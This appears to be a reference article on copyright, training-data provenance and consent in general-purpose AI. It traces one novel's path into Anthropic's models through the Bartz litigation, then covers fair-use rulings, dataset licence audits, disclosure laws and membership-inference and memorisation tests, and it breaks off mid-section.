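# Copyright, training data provenance and consent in general-purpose AI

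## How copyrighted works reach AI models, and why this is an open problem

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, learn from large collections of text, images, audio and video. Much of this material is under copyright, which gives the creator of an original work exclusive rights to copy, distribute, adapt and perform it. Developers have gathered a great deal of it without asking the copyright holders. Dozens of lawsuits over this practice were pending in the United States alone by May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

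The disputes tend to mix three questions, which can have different answers for the same book. Lawfulness is whether the law permitted the copying. Provenance is the record of where an item of training data came from, how the developer obtained it and under what terms. Consent is whether the rights holder (whoever owns the copyright, often the author or a publisher) agreed, and whether a refusal has any effect.

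### One novel's route into a model

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* is a convenient example because much of its path to AI models is on the public record. In August 2024, Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes copy by copy what Anthropic had done with their books.

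Anthropic acquired the novel at least four times. Three copies came from shadow libraries, which distribute pirated books and papers. A co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis in June 2021. In July 2022, the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror.

Anthropic also bought the novel in print. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find a legally safer way to get books. Turvey emailed major publishers about a licence, meaning permission to use works on agreed terms, but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages to make a new, searchable digital copy of each book, and threw the paper away.

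Text also arrives through crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages, and scraped web collections made up 82% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, by weight. Passages of a novel can enter this way even if the whole book never does. Anthropic may have picked up parts of the authors' books while collecting reviews, academic papers and blog posts, but neither side raised those copies in court, so the judge did not rule on them. The U.S. Copyright Office cautions that when developers call such material "publicly available", they may mean only that it is on the internet, which does not imply that anyone authorised its use.

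Anthropic put all its books in a central library that it planned to keep forever, including books it had decided not to train on. This mattered a great deal in the case. Deleting the files would not have settled the matter either. The law firm Cline Williams reports in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that, in the Copyright Office's view, discarding data after training does not change the infringement analysis.

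From the library, engineers assembled datasets, the collections of items that a model actually trains on. They tried more books, fewer books and different books to see which mix produced the best model. Each book they chose went through several more rounds of copying:

- A working copy went from the library into the training set.
- Software then produced a cleaned copy, without headers, footers and page numbers. At this stage Anthropic could also delete duplicates and unwanted books.
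- Further software turned the cleaned text into tokens, numbers that stand for short sequences of characters. The training process copied this version again and again.

Anthropic conceded that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that when developers clean training data, they sometimes remove the name of the author or copyright owner along with page elements such as headers and footers.

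Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. The weights start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. Developers want the model to learn patterns that carry over to new text, but models also memorise some training text closely enough to reproduce it.

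Developers and publishers dispute whether the weights then contain a copy of the novel. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in the model, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, replied that a model which produces near-identical text has in effect retained the original, whatever the technical process. In Bartz's case, the judge assumed, as the authors contended, that each finished model held "compressed" copies of their books and could have recited them almost word for word. The judge assumed this only for the purposes of the ruling, in which Anthropic had to win on facts read in the authors' favour, so it is weak evidence about how much of *The Lost Night* the weights contained. If weights can contain a novel, each download of them may be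 another copy of it. Other companies have downloaded the weights of Llama 3 models, which Meta published, and trained them further.

The final step is output to a user. Anthropic used software to filter both users' prompts and its models' responses, and the authors who sued it did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. This is little evidence of how well such filters work in general. Universal Music told the Copyright Office that it and other music publishers had found 500 instances in which a plain request for song lyrics produced nearly identical text. The publishers listed these instances in a separate suit against Anthropic.

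Legal scholars describe this route as a supply chain. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) traces it from creative works to what happens after generation, and *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) divides it into eight interconnected stages. There is therefore no single act of copying to judge. Different companies can be responsible for different stages, and a court may reach different conclusions about different copies of the same book.

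### Lawfulness, provenance and consent

Since copyright restricts copying, each of these copies needs either a licence or an exception, a rule that permits certain uses without the owner's permission. Anthropic relied on fair use, an exception that US courts judge on four factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), describes the ruling as a "mixed result". The court found that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

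That split makes it possible to consider the three questions separately. The first two rows below describe real copies of *The Lost Night*, and the third is hypothetical.

| Copy of the novel | Lawful? | Documented? | Agreed to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in print, scanned and used for training | Yes, as fair use | Yes, in Anthropic's own catalogue | No |
| Downloaded from a shadow library and kept | No | Yes, by file name or in a catalogue with title, author and ISBN | No |
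| Licensed by the rights holder, then stripped of its notices and merged into a larger dataset | Yes, within the terms of the licence | No | Yes |

The pirated copies had good records because two of the three collections had their own downloadable catalogues, and most Books3 file names identified the book. The hypothetical row is also plausible, because developers often save effort by using datasets that somebody else compiled. The Pile, a well-known example, merges 22 smaller collections, including Books3 and Wikipedia, whose text is often under a licence that lets anyone use it on stated conditions. Without records for each item, a developer who later uses such a dataset cannot tell which texts came with permission.

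Even when a company documents its training data, outsiders may not be able to use the records. Anthropic had a spreadsheet showing the data mixes for various models. It handed this over during the lawsuit but took it back in April 2025, and the U.S. District Court had not yet resolved the dispute over it when it ruled on fair use. Bartz could establish that Anthropic possessed her novel, but finding out which models had trained on which copy was much harder.

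### Why the problem stays open

This reference starts from section 2.3.6, "Risks of copyright infringement", of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The project grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and 96 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. They wrote for policymakers but did not recommend specific policies. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), already had a section on copyright.

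Bengio and the other contributors describe and diagram the problem as a chain of causes. More training data tends to make a better model, so developers collect more of it from the web, the obvious source, and take in more copyrighted material along the way. Rights holders respond by suing, or by trying to withdraw their work and close their sites to crawlers. These barriers also hinder crawlers that have nothing to do with AI. Developers, wary of lawsuits, avoid disclosing what they trained on.

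The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that more data typically improves a model but treats the amount a developer needs as an open question. Researchers at Cornell trained an image generator on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3% of the data behind Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. Apple found that data quality matters much more than quantity. But developers who want high-quality text still have reason to use copyrighted work, because edited books are among the best sources. The judge in Bartz's case found that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineering and computing power. That finding suggests that developers want copyrighted books largely because the alternatives cost more.

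The law also adds uncertainty. The US has fair use, the EU has a text and data mining exception that allows copying for automated analysis under set conditions, and Japan, Israel and Singapore have their own rules. These regimes differ on whether a developer may collect the data, what it may use the data for, and whether an output that resembles a protected work infringes. It is also unclear whether the developer or the user would be liable. As of December 2024, US courts were still working through these questions in cases such as the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

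Legal risk discourages disclosure, which the contributors consider a safety problem as well as a commercial one. With a list of a model's training sources, outside researchers can far more easily measure how likely it is to produce biased, private or copyrighted text. The spreadsheet in Bartz's case is consistent with legal risk discouraging disclosure, but it shows only how one company behaved after it was sued. Fear of lawsuits probably does not fully explain the secrecy, because developers also value data that their competitors lack and would have reason to say little even if the law were clear.

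Closing websites to crawlers has the widest side effects. Site owners generally welcome crawlers that send them readers, such as those of search engines, and want to keep out crawlers that gather material for a competing product. They can state this preference in a file called robots.txt, but they do not know whether AI developers will respect it. Bengio and the other contributors write that site owners have therefore been putting up more barriers since May 2024. Web search, archives, academic research, price comparison, accessibility tools and security applications all depend on crawling, so they lose access too. Large AI companies can cope best because they can pay for licences or build crawlers that get past the barriers. Smaller developers, and those in regions that existing AI products serve poorly, are less able to cope. The contributors also warn that the barriers may outlast the lawsuits,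 because a court can declare a use lawful without requiring site owners to reopen their sites.

With better tools, a developer could check the terms attached to each item, buy a licence automatically and trace where the item went afterwards. It would then have less need to take works without permission, and less to hide. Such tools do not yet work at the required scale. Around 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open repositories have wrong or missing licence information, and licences are sold through individually negotiated contracts, with no clear process for small creators. Turvey's abandoned emails to publishers suggest that even a well-funded buyer may find licensing more trouble than the alternatives.

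Controls on the finished model are no more dependable. Researchers can try to detect what a model has memorised, filter its outputs, or remove material from it afterwards (machine unlearning), but Bengio and the other contributors judge all three methods unreliable. Filtering has a conceptual difficulty as well as technical ones, because it requires judging whether a passage is substantially similar to a protected work, and nobody has a good automatic test for that.

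The second edition of the report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has no section on copyright. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other efforts such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. They attribute the omission to this change of scope, not to progress on the problem. A footnote lists copyright, with bias, environmental impacts and privacy, among the subjects of the broader 2025 edition. Section 2.3.6 of that edition is therefore still the series' most recent full treatment of copyright, and its writers finished it half a year before the ruling on *The Lost Night*.

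## Copyright: when copying works to train a model is lawful

US judges weigh four factors when they decide whether copying was fair use, the defence that Anthropic relied on:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing.
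3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

No single factor decides a case, but arguments about AI mostly concern purpose and market effect. The amount copied has mattered less. Developers nearly always copy whole works, and courts have accepted copying of entire works where the new purpose called for it. In 2015, for example, the federal appeals court in New York approved Google's scanning of entire books for a search engine.

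The developers' argument has three premises: training is transformative, the source of the copy does not matter, and training does not harm the market for the works. US judges have so far accepted that training a language model is transformative. The premise about sources did badly enough in Bartz's case that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. The premise about market harm is the least settled of the three, and strong evidence of harm could defeat fair use even where training is transformative.

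### Is training transformative?

Courts have found it fair use for plagiarism checkers and book search engines to copy whole texts in order to analyse them. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, concludes from these cases that copying that never conveys the author's expression to a new audience does not replace the original, and is fair unless it does significant harm to the market. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, wrote the brief for the court hearing the litigation against OpenAI. An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to the case, and this one supports neither side.

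In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted similar reasoning in Bartz's case and called the training "exceedingly transformative". Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled on a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. He also found the use highly transformative, according to PayAuthors' summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

Rights holders object that a model absorbs the expression in a work, which is what copyright protects, and that the developer then sells a product that competes with the work. Sag finds the claim about absorbing expression vague and thinks judges should look at what a model outputs under realistic conditions.

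However, a developer has already lost on this issue over a much simpler system. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, write headnotes for court opinions. Each headnote briefly states one point of law and is linked to the passage it comes from. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions, none under copyright. To train it, ROSS hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers took thousands of questions from Westlaw headnotes. The passage they graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

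The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying opinions, and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision that the copying was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It advertised its product against Westlaw by name, and some law firms switched.

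ROSS's case differs from Claude's because ROSS's product more closely resembled the material it trained on, not because its outputs copied more. A headnote leads a lawyer to the right passage. ROSS's search engine did the same job, and had learned to do it partly from the choices of Westlaw's editors. Claude, however, does many things that a novel does not. ROSS's tool was not generative and returned only passages from judges' opinions, so its search results contained no headnotes. Under Sag's rule, ROSS might therefore have expected to do fairly well.

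Many products fall in between. A chatbot that answers questions about the news does part of a newspaper's job, so the publishers suing OpenAI in New York have good reason to compare it to ROSS. But the Third Circuit's decision does not bind the judge there, because New York is in a different circuit.

### Does it matter where the copy came from?

A developer can argue that fair use depends on what someone does with a work, so it does not matter whether a copy used for training was pirated or bought. Chhabria largely accepted this argument. He treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as a step towards training, and considered them transformative because the training was. Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use, which the later training did not excuse.

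Sag, whose view is closer to Chhabria's, argues that getting works from unsavoury sources is not a distinct use, although lawful access may matter when a judge weighs market harm. The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its May 2025 report, saying that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case on its own.

Alsup's approach left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. It agreed terms with the authors in August 2025, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,109 each before fees. For comparison, a US court can award statutory damages, a sum per work that does not depend on proof of actual loss:

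| | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is therefore about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. Many objectors thought this was too low. The court answered that the authors could have lost at trial or on appeal, and that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might have raised constitutional problems.

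Lawyers' fees take $101.6 million and expenses may take another $21 million, leaving around $2,855 for each listed work. But only owners who file claims share the money, and by April 2026 they had claimed 440,490 of the works. If that number doesn't change, the payment would be a little over $3,100 per claimed work, which an author may have to split with a publisher.

The settlement pays nothing for most of the seven million or more copies Anthropic took from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, although many were presumably duplicates. It covers books that had a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and were registered with the Copyright Office in time. Owners of books it doesn't cover keep their right to sue.

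Class members gave up their claims about past inputs, meaning the pirating and copying of their books up to the point of any output. They kept any claims about outputs, and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Some objectors wanted the court to order models deleted or to set up a licensing scheme, but the judge said this went beyond the settlement.

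Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released language models had trained on either library. If that is right, the $1.5 billion is mostly the price of acquiring and keeping pirated books, and is weak evidence of what training on a book is worth. A developer who reads the case this way would buy its books, since a second-hand copy costs far less than $3,109. The settlement also sets no precedent. When the parties settled, Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, for permission to appeal the class certification. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training before the case ended.

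The source of the copies also counted against a developer in a German case. In July 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, against Suno, a US company whose models generate songs. Suno had trained its models in the United States, so the German judges had to apply American law. They spent 30 pages on fair use, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court found that Suno had scraped the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions, and so had no lawful access to them. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The ruling does not bind American courts, but it means that a company can train in the US and still lose in Europe.

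### Does training harm the market?

The simplest kind of harm is lost sales, where people get the book, or something very like it, from the model instead of buying it. Neither group of authors showed this. Bartz and her co-plaintiffs did not allege any infringing outputs, and Chhabria found that Llama could not reproduce enough of the thirteen authors' books to matter.

Both judges rejected rights holders' further argument that they lose licence fees whenever a developer trains without paying. Chhabria considered it circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge for that use. Sag agrees that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He adds that some developers take licences only to get access or avoid a lawsuit, which does not prove that a broader market exists, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible.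 The Copyright Office was more sympathetic to rights holders and said that unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences for that type of work are available or feasible. Under that approach, whether training is lawful could change as licensing develops.

"Market dilution" is a newer theory. A model trained on novels can produce many new ones cheaply, and together these may crowd out human authors even if none of them copies a sentence from an existing book. The Copyright Office gave the example of romance fiction. If thousands of AI-generated romances go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but thought that the fourth factor, which refers to the "effect" on the market, was broad enough to cover dilution.

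Alsup dismissed the idea, writing that the authors might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since that also leads to competing works. Chhabria thought this a bad comparison, because teaching a class of schoolchildren does not enable one person to generate countless books in almost no time. He expected dilution arguments to win future cases. Since Meta's use was highly transformative, the thirteen authors suing Meta needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had barely raised dilution and had no evidence of it. Meta therefore won, though Chhabria said the ruling affected only those thirteen authors.

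Sag replies that individual rights are poorly suited to a speculative, collective harm. One possible illustration is a novelist who loses sales to AI-generated romances. Leaving her books out of the training data would hardly have helped, because the model would have learned to write romances from other authors' books, so it is difficult to say that copying hers caused the loss. An obvious objection is that a developer could then escape responsibility by copying from everybody at once. Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may still count as a harm in appropriate circumstances.

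Whether the fourth fair use factor covers competition from works that copy nothing is a legal question. How that competition affects sales is an empirical question, which the court in *Kadrey* had no evidence to answer.

### The litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft

All three premises are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025, Stein's court received a dozen such cases to handle together (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If every work qualified, damages at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1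 billion.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reported that Microsoft makes this argument about the model behind its Copilot assistant. The news organisations replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

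The US government has sided with developers, telling Judge Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. This position is much more favorable to developers than the Copyright Office's report from the year before.

On 6 November Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs. Publishers, record companies and the unions for actors and screenwriters backed the plaintiffs. Library associations, technology companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed OpenAI and Microsoft. Authors Alliance did too, so writers' groups are not all on one side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. It told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers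 probably was not.

By 24 November the parties had finished their written arguments, but Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). In late October, Sag counted only two decisions on whether training a large language model on books is fair use, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* (both 2025). *Ross* is therefore the main American ruling of 2026, and it concerns a different kind of system. Rights holders continue to sue, and filed eight new AI copyright cases in November alone, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

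### Are the weights themselves a copy?

Even if fair use excuses every copy a developer makes while building a model, the model itself may still infringe copyright. If its weights contain a copy of a song, a company that offers the model in Germany or Britain may need a defence under that country's law, wherever the training took place. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contained copies of works used to train it.

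The London case was Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing article, but only if it contained a copy (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). The judge wrote that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). The model was therefore not an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied images during development. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and argues that an infringing copy does not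 have to contain an actual copy.

GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and a Munich court held that if a model can reproduce protected lyrics word for word, it may itself be a copy of them. The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that this treats statistical relationships as if they were stored text. The court nevertheless kept to its view in the *Suno* case, where it compared a model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which discards some of the original but is still a copy of it.

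The comparison with an MP3 file works well for a song that anyone can retrieve with a simple prompt. It is weaker for the rest of the training data, because an MP3 file reliably reproduces its recording and a model reproduces only some of the works it learned from. The two courts may also disagree less than it seems. The Munich case involved lyrics that the model could reproduce, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures, and both findings could be right. But the courts do differ on the law, because in Munich it is enough that someone can recover the work, while in London the model must contain it.

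The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany and the other member states, but probably won't in its first generative AI case. In that case, the Hungarian web publisher Like Company claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. The publisher also relied on a press publishers' right that covers only "online use", and in his view training is not an online use.

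Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered that training a model involves copying, but that the EU's text and data mining exception generally permits it, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Szpunar warned that some of his views on training were provisional. He was stricter about articles that Gemini fetches while answering a question. Google may infringe if the chatbot gets past a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows an article's way of telling the story so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

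Like Company's example probably fails that test. Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton described a pool, with measurements, that the article never mentioned. The judges have not yet ruled and do not have to follow Szpunar. If they follow him, they will leave open whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on.

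## Provenance: finding out what a model was trained on

The case that Like Company brought against Google was weakened partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on its articles. Many creators also lack evidence of whether their work was used. In a UK survey, 22% of artists said that AI developers had used their work for training, and 63% were unsure.

A creator might want to know what a dataset contains, whether a developer trained a particular model on a particular work, or which sources shaped a particular output. Each question needs different evidence. The Bartz case showed that it is much easier to prove that a developer has a book than to prove which models trained on it. A model trained on a book will also produce many sentences that the book did not influence. Lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence so far, including the records of pirated books at Anthropic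 and Meta, but few authors can afford to sue just to find out.

### What is in a dataset

Much of the evidence on dataset records comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that makes a model more helpful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions.

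For each dataset, the auditors gathered the licence information on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, and in any accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, since many notices cover only the code. Where they found several, they went by the strictest. Finally, they compared their results with what each site listed:

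| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listing differs from the auditors' finding | 57% | 65% | 46% |
| Listing is too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The middle row probably explains the claim in Bengio's 2025 report that around 60% of popular datasets have wrong or missing licence information. The report's 2024 interim edition gave the same figure, months before the auditors' next audit. The middle row is lower than the top one because the auditors found no licence for about 30% of the datasets, and a site that lists no licence for those datasets is correct.

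The errors could easily mislead a careful developer. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, the auditors classed 122 as non-commercial or academic only, and found no data licence for another 164. They think contributors often mistook the licence on the code for one on the data. However, their non-commercial category includes text generated by OpenAI's models, because OpenAI forbids using it to build competing models. Whether that term binds third parties is disputed.

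A dataset's licence also reflects only what its compiler permits, and the compiler often didn't write the text. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, therefore traced 3,916 datasets back to the terms of their original sources. Many datasets had a permissive licence, or none, although at least one of their sources restricted commercial use. These datasets made up 79% of the text (measured in tokens), 55% of the hours of speech and 65% of the hours of video.

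About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders from crawling videos even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence. That doesn't mean 70% of it infringes copyright, because terms of service are contracts and may not be enforceable against a dataset's users. Many of the restrictions on text came, again, from OpenAI and other AI companies rather than from authors.

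Both audits had to reconstruct by hand the information that compilers had failed to pass on. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that keeps this information from the start. Whenever the developer's software writes a training record to disk, the tool stores a fingerprint of the record and links it to the source document, the licence and the authors. It can keep these links when the text is converted to tokens, whereas ordinary software discards them at that stage. The developer can later list every record a particular person contributed to.

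Xue tested the tool on Chinese Wikipedia, where edit histories name the contributors. In a sample of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99. If that person withdrew consent, a developer who knew only that they were somewhere in the dataset would have to delete all 10,000 pages. Tracking slowed processing by at most 4% in one common software framework and 19% in another.

OriginBlame's main limitation is that it cannot add provenance records to an existing dataset. It also depends on author information in the source, and it records only the link from raw source to final record, not the steps in between. Shared authorship also makes withdrawal difficult. The most prolific "author" in the sample was a bot that had edited 79.5% of the pages, so withdrawing its contributions would delete most of the collection, including much of other people's writing.

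Finding the right records also doesn't remove them from a model already trained on them. Xue tried two unlearning methods on a small model, using exactly the records of three contributors. Afterwards, the model could still reconstruct 50–88% of the targeted answers from partial prompts.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers list the domain names that supplied the most scraped text, but not individual works. Kochetkov (2026) points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that rights holders have no other routine source of information, even for checking whether a developer respected an opt-out. Kochetkov coded 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents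 and found none that creates a general duty, owed to authors, to acknowledge the use of their works in training.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the data's sources, its amount, how the developer processed it, and whether it includes personal information or synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether any of it is under copyright.

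Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, so the answer to that last question will be yes for nearly any large web dataset, and an author learns almost nothing from it. Companies' own descriptions of their training data are often just as broad. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, lists information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers.

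Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, consider such disclosures too vague to be useful to creators. They argue that creators need to be able to submit a document and be told whether it was in the training data. No current policy requires developers to offer this.

Enforcement in California also looks weak. AB 2013 doesn't assign an agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A private party would have to show that the failure to disclose cost it money, which is harder than showing that a developer used its work. A developer that fears copyright suits might therefore rationally risk a penalty instead of disclosing honestly.

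Even a regulator with enough money and staff would struggle to check a summary without seeing the data. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labels in the United States. Food is much easier to test than a language model, yet when the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content.

### Testing whether a model trained on a work

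Membership inference uses a model's own predictions to test whether it was trained on a given passage. A model usually assigns a somewhat higher probability to text it has trained on than to similar text it hasn't. A simple test flags a passage as training data if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. However, this also flags text that is easy to predict anyway, such as a standard legal notice. Stronger tests therefore involve training several "reference" models, some with the passage and some without, to measure how much training on the passage changes its probability.

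Several early tests seemed to work well largely because of how researchers had built the test sets. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, so researchers would label Wikipedia articles from before a model's release as "used" and later articles as "unused". A test can then score well just by recognising older topics. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that the tests still distinguished older Wikipedia text from articles written after 2023 when the model had trained on neither. *SoK* (2024) reports a similar problem in six published test sets, where a program could distinguish "used" from "unused" texts by looking only at which words appeared, without consulting the model.

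Membership inference attacks lost most of their success on fairer test sets. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model may be trained on each text only once among trillions of tokens, so the text leaves little trace. Used and unused texts also overlap heavily, because people quote and copy each other. Better tests could help detect faint traces, but the overlap makes it unclear which texts count as "unused".

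The strongest recent tests do better than chance, but not by enough to settle most disputes. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports experiments that used many reference models, which would be far too expensive to train for a test of a leading commercial model. Tests are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random text used in training above a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In realistic settings, the score stayed below 0.7.

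In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many paragraphs to judge whether a model was trained on a whole document or collection, and got useful results where tests on short passages had failed. This helps a newspaper with a large archive more than someone who has written one short story. The method also needs comparable text that the model certainly hasn't seen, which for a published author might mean unpublished drafts.

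A modestly accurate test is poor evidence that a model was trained on a particular book. Suppose a test flags 5% of the books a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the developer used 100 out of 1,000 books, the test flags five of those and nine of the 900 it didn't use. Only five of the 14 flagged books, or about 36%, were in the training data, and the test missed 95 of the 100 books used. If the developer had used 500 of the 1,000 books, the same test would flag 25 correctly and five wrongly, so about 83% of the flags would be right. The reliability of a flag therefore depends heavily on how likely the developer was to have used the book in the first place, which is often what is in dispute.

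### What a model can recite

Memorisation can provide much stronger evidence, but only for some works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. All 200 were in Books3, the pirated collection that Meta and others trained on.

They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

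P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products shrink quickly. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the probability of the whole continuation is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success per 1,000 attempts on average. They had access to the weights, so they could read off the token probabilities instead of making those attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which meant roughly 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

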